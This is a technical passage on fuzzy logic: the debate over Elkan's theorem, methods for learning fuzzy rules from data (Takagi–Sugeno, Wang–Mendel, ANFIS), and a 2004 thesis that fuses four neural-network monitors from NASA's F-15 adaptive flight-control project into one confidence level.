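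Elkan had answered part of this. Intuitionistic logic, a stricter system used in the foundations of mathematics, also drops the law, and the collapse still follows if its equivalences replace the classical ones. Ruspini objected that intuitionistic logic has a different NOT, so there is no more reason to apply its equivalences to fuzzy logic than to apply the classical ones. Thirteen years later, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) were still clarifying the matter with simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*.

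The fuzzy logicians had the stronger argument, because the collapse depends entirely on a rule they do not accept. But the theorem matters in practice, because an engineer who simplifies a fuzzy rule's conditions using the laws of ordinary logic may change the rule's firing strength, and with it the controller's output.

### Few rules, short chains and patient tuning

Elkan's practical diagnosis doesn't depend on the theorem. Elkan listed five things that nearly all working fuzzy controllers had in common:

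- They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
- No rule used another rule's conclusion as a condition.
- The rules linked sensor readings directly to control settings, without a causal model of the plant.
- People or algorithms tuned the numbers in repeated trials.
- They used fuzzy operators such as minimum and maximum.

He thought the last of these was inessential. The others ease the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which part of a system to change when only its overall performance is visible. When a system has few rules and does not chain them, a change has local effects. Numerical values can be adjusted in small steps, and many trials show whether each adjustment helped. Assilian had tuned his steam-engine rules this way.

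If Elkan was right, other systems of rules with adjustable numbers would have worked too. He also searched more than 1.3 million papers and found no expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets named several that they said had been used in fields such as medical diagnosis and factory scheduling.

Hamid Berenji, who worked on control at NASA Ames Research Center, thought Elkan had reversed cause and effect. He argued that fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy set covers a wide range of readings and overlaps with its neighbours. He also pointed to layered controllers, including one for a helicopter, in which the results of one level feed the rules of the next. Mamdani gave a related reason for fuzzy control's success. Retuning a PID controller changes its behaviour everywhere, whereas changing a fuzzy rule affects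 only one region, and the overlap keeps the transition to neighbouring regions smooth.

These explanations are compatible. Overlapping sets may well be why the rule base stays small and easy to tune, but they are one of several ways to interpolate between rules. Mamdani himself wrote that industrial success does not prove fuzzy logic philosophically correct, just as logic circuits do not prove Boole's laws of thought.

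B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University added a case from outside fuzzy logic. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, attached numerical certainty factors to its rules, and researchers had argued at length over whether this was the right arithmetic. When two of them made the certainty factors much coarser, MYCIN solved the test cases as well as before. Its medical knowledge was rich enough to settle each case clearly, so fine differences in certainty didn't matter. Good test results for a fuzzy system can likewise provide very little evidence about its arithmetic.

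### Is probability enough?

Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, of the University of Western Australia, made a different criticism. They imagined a man, John Doe, whose plane has crashed in a remote place. With no news of survivors, someone might give "John Doe is alive" the degree 0.5. Zadeh's rules then give 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and also to "John Doe is both dead and alive", which is impossible.

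They argued that a machine reasoning with incomplete knowledge has to use probability, which gives the impossible statement a probability of zero. They cited Richard Cox, who had derived the rules of probability from general requirements of consistency on degrees of belief. They took his result to mean that any other method of this kind leads to contradictions.

Dubois, Prade and Smets distinguished a degree of truth from uncertainty about whether a statement is true, which answers the example. John Doe is either alive or dead, and the 0.5 expresses ignorance about which. Zadeh had published a separate theory of possibility for such cases in 1978. With no information, "alive" and "dead" each have possibility 1, and "alive and dead" has possibility 0. The theory also gives each statement a degree of necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so "alive" and "dead" each have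 necessity 0. A possibility of 1 with a necessity of 0 expresses complete ignorance, while a probability of 0.5 would look the same for a man nobody has heard from and for the toss of a fair coin.

Zadeh's reply to the claim that probability is enough depends on there being more than one kind of uncertainty. Chandrasekaran, who doubted much else about fuzzy sets, agreed that words like "bald" and "large" are not simply probabilistic.

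In Elkan's example of combining evidence, the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives 0.5 for "watermelon". Elkan thought the answer should be higher, because each sign makes the other stronger evidence. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that he had defined a watermelon as a melon that is both red inside and green outside, and the probability of two things together can't exceed the probability of either. They were right about the example as he stated it, but Elkan's broader point still holds. The right way to combine two signs depends on what they are signs of, and a fixed operator combines them the same way in every case.

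This objection applies to a fuzzy monitor if its users read the confidence level as the strength of their belief that the network's output is correct, because the probabilists said that representing strength of belief requires probability.

### Control corrects its own mistakes

Another reason for caution is an inference from how these systems work, not an experimental result. A controller acts on the plant, measures the result, and acts again. If the train's brakes are 30% too strong, the next predictions show the train stopping short, and the controller eases off. The membership functions do not have to be exactly right, because the next measurement reveals much of the error.

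Suppose a controller should remove half of the remaining error at each step, but its rules are a fifth too weak, so it removes only 40%. After five steps, an initial error of 10 units has shrunk to about 0.8 instead of 0.3, so the plant still ends up close to its target.

Suppose the fuzzy system reports a confidence level of 0.72 for a learned component when it should be 0.6, making it a fifth too high. If the aircraft or car uses the component's output whenever the level is above 0.7, it will wrongly do so every time this situation arises. The monitors' next readings don't reveal the mistake, because they measure things like the familiarity of an image and not whether the confidence level was right. Somebody can discover the mistake only by later finding out whether the component's output was correct and comparing that with the confidence level.

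The same gap affects hand tuning. Assilian could see the pressure drift on a plot within minutes, and a kiln operator can inspect the clinker. The designer of a confidence level has no comparable check without a record of the component's right and wrong outputs. In a safety-critical system, that record will probably contain few of the wrong outputs that matter most.

The kilns and trains show that approximate rules can work when feedback from the plant keeps correcting their errors, although a badly tuned feedback loop can oscillate. A confidence level compared with a threshold gets no such correction, so its accuracy needs separate evidence. Even so, a level far from the threshold can be quite inaccurate without changing any decision.

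## Rules learned from data (1985–1993)

The designer of a confidence level may have a record of the learned component's performance that pairs the monitor readings at each moment with a correctness score from 0 to 1, calculated afterwards. For a runway detector, the score could be the overlap between the box the network drew and the true outline of the runway. An algorithm can then choose the rules, the membership functions or both, so that the confidence level is close to the recorded scores. Three methods from 1985 to 1993 can do this. Their inventors intended them for modelling and control, but the same arithmetic works for monitors.

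### Rules that conclude in formulas

Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept fuzzy conditions but replaced the fuzzy set in each rule's conclusion with a linear formula. They showed how to find the numbers in the formulas from recorded inputs and outputs, and applied the method to a water-cleaning process and a steel-making converter. For two readings, rule i of a Takagi–Sugeno system has the form

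if x₁ is Aᵢ and x₂ is Bᵢ, then zᵢ = pᵢx₁ + qᵢx₂ + rᵢ

Each rule produces a number zᵢ, and the output is the average of these numbers, weighted by the rules' firing strengths:

z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This method needs no defuzzification because it doesn't merge the rules' outputs into a single shape. In the simplest version, pᵢ and qᵢ are zero and each rule outputs a constant rᵢ.

Take the readings 0.3 and 0.8 again, with the hand-written rules used earlier and the constants 0.75 for high, 0.5 for medium and 0.25 for low. Designers often use the product for AND in these systems, which gives the following firing strengths:

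| Rule | Firing strength | Constant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good and normal | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| good and bad | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| normal and normal | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| normal and bad | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The firing strengths add up to 1, so the confidence level is the sum of the contributions, 0.45. The Mamdani system with the centroid gave 0.47.

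A full linear formula lets the conclusion vary within a rule's region. If the "normal and bad" rule had the conclusion 0.9 − 0.4x₁ − 0.5x₂, it would give 0.38 for these readings and 0.2 for readings of 0.5 and 1. However, three coefficients are harder to interpret than the word "low". According to the textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems*, the drawback of such systems is that they are less intuitive than Mamdani's.

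Their advantage for fitting is that, once the membership functions are fixed, the output is linear in the unknown numbers of the conclusions. The firing strengths depend only on the readings, so they are known for every record. If the readings 0.3 and 0.8 went with a correctness score of 0.4, the four constants should satisfy

0.16r₁ + 0.24r₂ + 0.24r₃ + 0.36r₄ = 0.4

Every record adds one equation of this kind. The full rule base has nine unknown constants, or 27 unknowns if each rule has a linear formula, and a few hundred records give far more equations than any choice of numbers can satisfy. The method of least squares picks the numbers that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the matrix A has a row for each record and a column for each unknown, and b lists the scores, the solution is

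r = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb

This takes one calculation and no starting guess, and no other constants fit those records better. The output sets of a Mamdani system can't be fitted this way, because clipping them and taking the centroid make the output depend on their shapes in a complicated way.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the records determine every unknown. If the two monitors never gave bad readings together, the column for "bad and bad" contains only zeros, and any constant for that rule fits equally well. *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* (Jang and Sun, 1995) describes a calculation that avoids the inverse by processing the records one at a time. It starts every unknown at zero, so the constant for "bad and bad" would stay at zero. Zero is a cautious confidence level, but in a system that reports risk it would mean "no risk" in a situation nobody had recorded.

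### One rule from each record

Least squares needs a rule base to start from. Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples*, gave a method that produces the rules themselves, in five steps:

1. Divide the range of each reading, and of the score, into fuzzy sets. Here these are the familiar "good", "normal" and "bad" for readings, and "low", "medium" and "high" for the score.
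2. Turn each record into a rule by replacing every number with the set it fits best. In the record (0.3, 0.8; score 0.4), the first reading is normal to the degree 0.6, the second is bad to the degree 0.6, and the score is medium to the degree 0.6. The rule is "normal and bad gives medium".
3. Give the rule a degree by multiplying the three memberships: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If several rules have the same conditions but different conclusions, keep the one with the highest degree.
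4. Enter the surviving rules in a table with one cell for each combination of conditions, together with any rules that experts have written.
5. Calculate the output for new readings from the rules in the table, for example with the weighted average of peaks.

A second record, (0.4, 0.9; score 0.2), shows how the third step settles a conflict. It produces "normal and bad gives low" with a degree of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. This is higher than 0.216, so the second rule replaces the first. With two more records, the table looks like this:

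| Record | Rule | Degree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.8; 0.4) | normal and bad gives medium | 0.216 | dropped |
| (0.4, 0.9; 0.2) | normal and bad gives low | 0.512 | kept |
| (0.1, 0.2; 0.7) | good and good gives high | 0.384 | kept |
| (0.1, 0.6; 0.55) | good and normal gives medium | 0.512 | kept |

For readings of 0.3 and 0.8, two of the three surviving rules fire, with strengths of 0.36 and 0.16. The confidence level is (0.36 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.5) / 0.52, or about 0.33, although the record with these readings had a score of 0.4. The cells "good and bad" and "normal and normal" are still empty. Dividing by 0.52 spreads their missing weight over the other rules, so a reader can't tell from the confidence level that any weight was missing.

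If both readings are 1, no rule fires and the formula divides zero by zero. The records are least likely to cover such cases because monitors rarely all give bad readings at once in ordinary operation. In the fourth step, an expert can fill this gap by writing the rule "bad and bad gives low" without waiting for such a case.

The method is quick because it passes through the data only once, and it never moves the fuzzy sets, so the words in the rules keep the meaning the designer gave them. It settles conflicts more crudely, using a degree that measures how close a record lies to the centre of its sets and ignores how many other records agree. The single record below the first one in the table would still override fifty records like the first. In this example the cautious rule happens to win, but a record of (0.5, 1; score 0.75) has the highest possible degree, 1, and would make "normal and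 bad" give high confidence because of one lucky output. Least squares would have averaged that output with the others.

Membership in the output set "low" falls to zero at a score of 0, and membership in "high" falls to zero at 1, so a completely wrong output, which scores 0, belongs to no set. Its rule would have a degree of zero, and the method would ignore the worst failures in the record. Extending the outer sets to the ends of the scale solves this. If a component's outputs can only be right or wrong, it makes more sense to average the results of many similar moments first.

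### Fitting the membership functions as well

Least squares and the Wang–Mendel method both take the membership functions as given. Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, adjusted them to the data as well. The name stands for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, and the idea is to lay out a Takagi–Sugeno system as a network of five layers, which an algorithm can then train much as it trains a neural network. For readings of 0.3 and 0.8 and the constants used above, the layers calculate the following:

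1. The first layer computes how far each reading belongs to each of its sets, for instance 0.4 for "good" and 0.6 for "normal" with the first reading.
2. The second multiplies these degrees to get the firing strengths 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36.
3. The third divides each firing strength by the sum of them all. With the triangles the sum is already 1, but with most other curves it is not.
4. The fourth multiplies each result by the conclusion of its rule, giving 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.09.
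5. The fifth adds these up to 0.45.

Only the first and fourth layers contain numbers that training can change. The first holds the shapes of the membership functions, and the fourth holds the conclusions. Jang preferred smooth curves to triangles, because the training needs slopes and a triangle has corners. One suitable curve is the generalised bell,

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|²ᵇ)

where c sets the centre, a the width and b the steepness of the sides.

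Each round of training has two halves. In the first, the membership functions stay fixed while the records pass through the network, and least squares finds the best conclusions. In the second, the conclusions stay fixed and the algorithm works backwards from the errors to calculate how a small change in each a, b and c would alter the total squared error. It then moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Jang and Sun found that training took about ten times as long without least squares. Least squares finds the best conclusions for the current membership functions, but training may not find the best membership functions.

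The second half has a simple effect on the rules. Increasing the firing strength of a rule pulls the output towards that rule's conclusion, at the rate

∂z/∂wᵢ = (zᵢ − z) / Σw

Suppose the network gives 0.45 where the recorded score is 0.40. The output is too high, so the algorithm strengthens the rule "normal and bad", whose output is 0.25, and weakens the rule "good and normal", whose output is 0.75. It can do this only by changing the curves, so it widens "bad" to make a reading of 0.8 fit it better and narrows "good" to make a reading of 0.3 fit it less well. These changes reduce the error in the output regardless of what people mean by "good" and "bad".

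Jang tested the method on the Mackey–Glass series, a standard benchmark of irregular-looking values generated by a differential equation. The system predicted the series six steps ahead from four earlier values. With two fuzzy sets for each input, it had 16 rules. Its eight bell curves took 24 numbers to define, and the rules' conclusions took another 80. Jang trained the system on 500 examples and measured its errors on the next 500. The error in this table, from Jang and Sun's account, is the typical size of a prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the series.

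| Method | Training examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ANFIS | 500 | 0.007 |
| Neural network trained by back-propagation | 500 | 0.02 |
| Sixth-order polynomial | 500 | 0.04 |
| Cascade-correlation neural network | 500 | 0.06 |
| Autoregressive model | 500 | 0.19 |
| Linear prediction | 2,000 | 0.55 |

The back-propagation network had about 540 adjustable numbers, five times as many as ANFIS. The comparison is a little uneven, because Jang took four of the competing results from an earlier publication instead of running those methods himself. The series was also easier to predict than a monitoring record, because it was computed from an equation. It had no measurement noise, and the test examples came from the same equation as the training examples.

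A system with 104 adjustable numbers can fit the noise in its training data. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the manual for a current version of the method, recommends setting some data aside for validation. During training, the error on the training data usually keeps falling, while the error on the validation data falls and then rises. The user keeps the membership functions from the point where the validation error was lowest. This guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't test the system on conditions missing from both sets, such as snow when all the data come from one sunny month.

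The number of rules is a separate problem. A table with a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets needs 1,024 rules for ten readings, even if each reading has only two sets. Jang and Sun describe two ways to reduce this number. One splits the space of readings like a decision tree, and the other places rules only where data occur. They concede that the tree's fuzzy sets usually have no clear meaning in words. Later methods also add rules as new data arrive.

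### What universal approximation promises

Around 1990, several groups proved nearly simultaneously that fuzzy systems are universal approximators. Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Fuzzy basis functions, universal approximation, and orthogonal least-squares learning*, gave one of these proofs. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε, however small, there is a fuzzy system F with

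|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in that range

Their proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Roughly, a family of functions can approximate every continuous function if it contains the constants, contains the sum and product of any two of its members and, for any two points, includes a function with different values at them. Fuzzy systems that use bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves, multiply to evaluate AND and output a weighted average have these properties.

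The theorem does not guarantee that the rules will be few or readable. In the proof, the sum of two fuzzy systems is a fuzzy system with one rule for every pair of rules in the originals, so two systems with 10 rules each become one with 100. Each new condition is the product of two old ones and may have no sensible name, even if both old ones did. If a given accuracy requires 11 fuzzy sets for each reading, a full table has 121 rules for two monitors and 14,641 for four.

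The theorem also assumes a known function, but a designer has only a finite number of noisy records. Two fuzzy systems can match on every record and still give completely different confidence levels for a pair of readings that nobody recorded. One of them may have the accuracy stated in the theorem, but the designer cannot tell which from the data. Rules with linear conclusions are even less reliable away from the data, because a formula fitted to readings below 0.5 may give a confidence level of 1.3 or −0.2 outside that range.

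A better approximation cannot improve the monitors either. If the component is right half the time when the readings are 0.3 and 0.8, the ideal function gives 0.5 there, and no fuzzy system can tell from those readings when the component is right. Polynomials and ordinary neural networks are also universal approximators, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer fuzzy rules to them. Jang and Sun point out that, under minor conditions, a Takagi–Sugeno system with constant conclusions computes the same function as a radial basis function network, a type of neural network. The fuzzy version differs in that people can read its rules, as long as the words in them still mean what they seem to mean.

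### When "good" no longer means good

Fitting can destroy that meaning. For example, a component might always be right while a monitor's error reading is below 0.6. Its correctness then falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 as the reading rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and stays at 0.2 above that. A system with three sets can reproduce this exactly if training changes their shapes and positions. "Good" is then completely true up to 0.6 and falls to zero at 0.7, "normal" peaks at 0.7, and "bad" is completely true from 0.8.

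The confidence levels are perfect, but a reading of 0.55, which the original triangles rated 0.9 normal and 0.1 bad, now counts as fully good. Someone who checks the rule "if the reading is good, confidence is high" will probably picture a much smaller error. If an engineer later adds a rule by hand, such as "if both readings are good, continue the automatic landing", it will fire at full strength in conditions the engineer never meant to include.

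Sets can also shift until they almost coincide. If this happens to "good" and "normal", their rules fire about equally for every record, and the data determine only the sum of their conclusions. Conclusions of 0.9 and 0.7 then produce a confidence level of 0.8, and so do 1.9 and −0.3. Least squares can return either pair, even though a confidence of −0.3 is meaningless. The pairs give different results when a new reading fits one set slightly better than the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first pair gives 0.82 and the second gives 1.02, which is above the maximum confidence level of 1.

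J. Valente de Oliveira (1999), in *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization*, observed that fuzzy systems optimised in this way generally can't provide an interpretation in words, and proposed that the optimisation itself should respect a list of properties that make membership functions meaningful. Constraints of this kind typically include:

- a small number of sets for each reading;
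- a limit on how much neighbouring sets may overlap;
- coverage, so that every possible reading belongs clearly to at least one set;
- a peak of 1 for every set, so that some reading fits the word completely;
- fixed positions for the peaks that have an obvious meaning, such as "good" at an error of 0.

The algorithm can add a penalty to the error whenever a curve breaks one of these constraints, or it can move the curve back within them after each step. Similar limits can keep the conclusions between 0 and 1.

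Constraints usually make the fit worse. If the three triangles in the last example must keep their peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the readings are spread evenly over the scale, least squares gives constants of about 0.98, 1.03 and −0.01. The confidence level is then 0.82 for a reading of 0.6, where the component is still always right, and 0.41 for a reading of 0.8, where it is right only a fifth of the time. The second error is the dangerous one because the system reports twice the confidence it should.

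A fourth set removes the conflict in this case. With triangles that peak at 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and constants of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the system fits the component exactly. A person can also give the sets accurate names, such as "good", "tolerable", "poor" and "bad". With two monitors, the table grows from 9 rules to 16.

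## One confidence level from four monitors of a flight-control network (2004)

In *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*, Mladenovski (2004) used hand-written fuzzy rules to combine the readings of four monitors of a neural network into one confidence level. The network kept learning during flight and was part of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, experimental software for a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The work was a master's thesis at West Virginia University, one of NASA's partners in the project.

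The software was meant to learn how a damaged aircraft responded to its controls and so help the pilot land after a major failure or combat damage. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the project also aimed to develop ways of verifying such networks for flight-critical use. Ground tests alone can't verify a network that learns in flight, because it soon differs from the one that engineers tested.

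### A network that stores corrections

The flight controller relied on 26 numbers called stability and control derivatives. Each one describes how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to a change, such as how much the pitching moment changes when the tail surfaces move. Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003), in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control*, described how the software estimates them:

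1. A first neural network, which engineers trained on wind-tunnel data before the flight, supplies a baseline value for each derivative. It doesn't learn in flight.
2. A parameter identification program compares the aircraft's motion over the last ten seconds with the movements of its control surfaces, and estimates the actual derivatives.
3. A second network, called a dynamic cell structure, learns the difference between the two values and stores it by flight condition, such as speed and angle of attack.
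4. The controller uses the baseline value plus the stored correction.

The second network is necessary because the parameter identification program has no long-term memory and cannot produce a valid estimate until the aircraft manoeuvres. In smooth flight, the network supplies a correction it learned earlier under similar conditions.

The team got an unplanned test of this arrangement because engineers had mistakenly trained the first network on data for square engine nozzles, when the aircraft now had round ones. Williams reported in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team decided not to retrain the network, to see whether the other two programs would find the error. In flights in the summer of 2003, the estimate of one pitch derivative differed from the baseline by more than 50%. The software recorded its corrections on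 these flights but did not pass them to the controller, so a bad correction could not endanger the aircraft. In the next phase, the software was supposed to pass its corrections to the controller.

A dynamic cell structure consists of connected neurons, each of which represents a location in the data. When a new sample arrives, training moves the closest neuron and its neighbours towards it and adjusts the strength of the connections. Training also adds neurons, up to a fixed limit. In one simulated flight, Hageman and colleagues ended up with 19 neurons and 68 connections. They had first put all 26 corrections into a single network, but it trained slowly and the corrections for different axes interfered with each other, so they split it into five.

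### Four distances

All four monitors measure distances between the latest sample and the network's neurons:

- the distance to the best matching unit, which is the closest neuron;
- the distance to the second closest neuron;
- the average distance to the neighbours of the closest neuron, meaning those connected to it;
- the average distance to the neurons that are not its neighbours.

To see how the monitors behave, suppose a toy network has four neurons on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 6, each connected to the next.

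| Sample at | Closest | Second closest | Neighbours | Non-neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 9.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

A sample at 9 lies outside everything the network has learned, and all four distances are large. But the second row is a problem for a rule base that treats every large distance as bad. The network has a neuron exactly at 6, yet the other three distances are larger than for the sample at 1.2 because the network has few neurons in that region. In a healthy network that covers a wide range of flight conditions, the distance to non-neighbours should be large.

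The monitors are also far from independent, as Mladenovski acknowledged, because they compare the same sample with the same neurons. Four bad readings from them are therefore much weaker evidence than four from unrelated monitors.

Small distances show that the network represents its training data well, but the data may be wrong. The parameter identification program estimated 13 of the 26 derivatives and took the rest from the first network. Hageman and colleagues noted that if the first network's values are wrong, the program's estimates shift to compensate. The second network can then learn the distorted correction perfectly, with all four distances close to zero.

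Williams describes a separate safety monitor in the aircraft's software that could catch some of these cases. It checked whether the derivatives were within known limits, and took the system out of its current mode after one large violation or a persistent smaller one. This check cannot detect a wrong derivative that is within those limits.

### Dividing by the largest error so far

The fuzzy sets need readings between 0 and 1, but a distance has no natural upper limit. Mladenovski therefore divided each monitor's raw error e by the largest error that the same monitor had given up to that moment:

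xₜ = eₜ / max(e₁, e₂, …, eₜ)

His reason was that the errors are usually very high when the network starts learning and then decrease. If a fault or a sudden change in the data occurs later, the scaled reading jumps towards 1.

The thesis does not test this scaling separately, so the problems here are inferences from the formula. The main one is that a scaled reading depends on the history of the flight as well as on the current error. A raw error of 2 becomes 0.2 if the monitor has previously peaked at 10, but 1.0 if 2 is the highest error so far. With the triangular sets used earlier, 0.2 is mostly good and 1.0 is completely bad, although the network fits the sample equally well in both cases.

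The table follows the same four errors in two flights, one with an early peak of 10 and one without any earlier errors.

| Raw error | Reading after a peak of 10 | Reading without an earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

In the second flight, the error quadruples while the reading stays at 1.0. Any error above the previous maximum gives this reading, whether it exceeds that maximum by 1% or by a factor of ten.

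An early peak causes the opposite and more dangerous problem. If a faulty sensor produces a single raw error of 100, any error of 10 later in the flight gives a reading of only 0.1. The other monitors may not help, because such an extreme sample is far from every neuron and raises all four maxima.

Scaling each monitor by its own previous peak can also reverse the order of the readings. The closest neuron is never farther away than the second closest, but if their distances are 2 and 5 and the previous peaks were 2 and 50, the scaled readings are 1.0 and 0.1. A rule that compares these readings would then compare the monitors' histories instead of the distances.

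If the maximum slowly decayed, old peaks would eventually stop affecting the readings, but it would also fall to the level of any constant error, however small, and that error would then have a reading of 1. A fixed ceiling would probably work better. Engineers would choose it from recorded flights and simulated failures and count every error above it as 1, so they wouldn't need to know the largest possible error. They might have to recalculate the ceiling when they retune the network, though. Hageman and colleagues could change the weight of each input between flights, and if the monitors use the same weighted inputs, their distances change as well.

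The scaling also makes the confidence level harder to calibrate, because the same level can correspond to small raw errors on one flight and large ones on another. A threshold that works on one flight may be wrong on the next.

### Eighty-one rules

Each scaled reading can be good, normal or bad. Mladenovski wanted a rule for every combination so that the system would always have an answer. With n such sets for each of k monitors, this takes nᵏ rules. Three sets for four monitors give 3⁴ = 81 rules, while four sets would give 256 and five 625. The computer has to process the rules for every new sample, and Mladenovski considered 81 manageable.

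He first considered low, medium and high confidence for the output. With only these three levels, too many of the 81 rules would have shared the same conclusion, so he added "very low" and "very high".

The thesis includes plots of the membership functions but not their parameters or the list of rules, so a reader can't check how Mladenovski filled the table. One simple scheme, which is not necessarily his, is to give a normal reading one point and a bad reading two, and then add up the points:

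| Points | Number of rules | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 5 | very high |
| 2–3 | 26 | high |
| 4 | 19 | medium |
| 5–6 | 26 | low |
| 7–8 | 5 | very low |

The scheme is tidy, but it still gives high confidence when one reading is completely bad and the other three are perfect. That may be reasonable if the bad reading is the distance to non-neighbours, but it is harder to defend if it is the distance to the closest neuron, which supplies the network's answer. A designer who wants to treat the monitors differently has to consider the combinations behind the 81 rules one by one, which is a lot of work.

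Mladenovski chose a Mamdani system over a Takagi–Sugeno system because it is simple and its conclusions are words. He also thought that finding the coefficients of the Takagi–Sugeno system's linear formulas would require a learning process, and that adapting them during flight might be too slow. With four readings, each formula has five coefficients, so 81 rules have 405 in total.

The argument about speed is weak, because nothing requires the coefficients to change in flight. Engineers could fit them beforehand by least squares if they had a record of how accurate the network's corrections were. Such a record is difficult to obtain from a real aircraft but easier to obtain from a simulator. Hageman and colleagues calculated reference values for the derivatives from the simulator's aerodynamic model and compared the software's estimates with them.

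He also rejected Kosko's additive model, which adds the rules' conclusions instead of taking their maximum. He objected that it accepts only exact inputs and allows only the centroid for defuzzification. Neither restriction would have affected his system, which has exact inputs and uses the centroid.

### Smooth curves, the centroid and a traffic light

Mladenovski first used triangular membership functions, but the resulting confidence level did not change smoothly and was too low even when the readings were close to 0. He replaced the triangles with a curve that slopes down from 1 for "good", a bell-shaped curve for "normal" and a curve that slopes up to 1 for "bad", and used similar curves for the output. With these curves, the confidence level was smoother and higher in every simulated flight.

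Smooth curves help because they are nearly flat at the ends of the scale. A reading of 0.1 has a membership of 0.8 in the set "good" with the triangles and 0.92 with a typical smooth curve. The following calculation suggests that this flatness is only a small part of the explanation. It uses the points scheme and five triangular output sets with peaks at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Readings | Input curves | AND | Confidence level |
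|---|---|---|---|
| four of 0 | triangles | minimum | 0.92 |
| four of 0.1 | triangles | minimum | 0.74 |
| four of 0.1 | smooth | minimum | 0.76 |
| four of 0.1 | triangles | product | 0.88 |

With the triangles, a reading of 0.1 is also normal to the degree 0.2. If all four readings are 0.1 and AND takes the minimum, the rule for four normal readings fires with a strength of 0.2, the same as a rule for three good readings and one normal one. That first rule then pulls the centroid down even though none of the readings fits its condition well. If AND takes the product instead, the rule's strength is only 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. So with four monitors, the choice of AND can matter more than the shape of the curves, but Mladenovski compared only different curves.

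He then compared two defuzzification methods. After a simulated failure, the mean of maximum made the confidence level oscillate in ways that usually did not match the monitors, and at times the level hardly responded to the failure. The method had produced the same kinds of jumps and flat stretches with two monitors. He judged that the centroid worked best, partly because it followed the same pattern as his second fusion method, based on Dempster–Shafer theory. That agreement is weak support because both methods used the same scaled readings. Neither comparison measured how accurate the network's corrections were.

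For users who don't need a number, Mladenovski proposed skipping defuzzification and showing the output set with the highest degree as a traffic light:

- very high: green;
- high: green and yellow;
- medium: yellow;
- low: yellow and red;
- very low: red.

A pilot can read this display at a glance, but it can jump as the mean of maximum does. If "high" and "low" have almost the same degree, a small change in one reading can switch the display from green and yellow to yellow and red without passing through yellow alone. The display would be steadier if it used the centroid and divided the scale into five ranges, although it could still flicker when the level is near a boundary.

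### Fusion in stages

A fifth monitor would increase the rule base from 81 rules to 243, and ten monitors would need 59,049. Faster computers can process that many rules, but people still have to write and check them. Xiong and Litz (2002) warned that a rule base with too many detailed rules is hard for people to check and understand.

One remedy is to merge the readings in stages. Two small systems each combine two monitors, and a third combines their results. With three sets for every value, each system has nine rules, so four monitors need 27 rules instead of 81. Eight monitors need seven such systems with 63 rules in total, instead of 6,561. In general, merging k monitors in pairs takes

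(k − 1) × n²

rules, which increases in proportion to the number of monitors. Zhou and Raju, in *On Structuring the Rules of a Fuzzy Controller*, proposed a related structure for controllers of large plants, in which separate fuzzy systems run in parallel and a coordinator above them handles their interactions.

Aja-Fernández and Alberola-López (2006) point out in *Matrix-Based Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* that splitting a system into stages reduces the number of rules only if there are few enough intermediate variables. If the first stage turned four readings into four new values, the last stage would still need 81 rules.

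Using only a few intermediate values also loses information. With the two-monitor rules used earlier, "good and bad" and "normal and normal" both lead to medium confidence. The next stage receives the same value in both cases, so none of its rules can respond to the one bad reading. A full table of 81 rules can treat the two cases differently.

Using stages can also further lower the highest confidence level that the centroid can produce. In the two-monitor example, perfect readings produced a confidence level of only 0.75. If two such results enter a second stage with the same rules, as errors of 0.25, the confidence level for four monitors with perfect readings is 0.625. A third stage, for eight monitors, reduces this to about 0.57. Stretching each result before passing it to the next stage prevents this loss.

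The designer must also decide which monitors to group. For future work on his Dempster–Shafer method, Mladenovski suggested grouping strongly correlated monitors, combining the monitors within each group first, and then combining the groups. This would suit fuzzy rules too. The distances to the closest and second closest neurons could form one group, while a monitor that measures something else, such as the health of a sensor, belongs in another.

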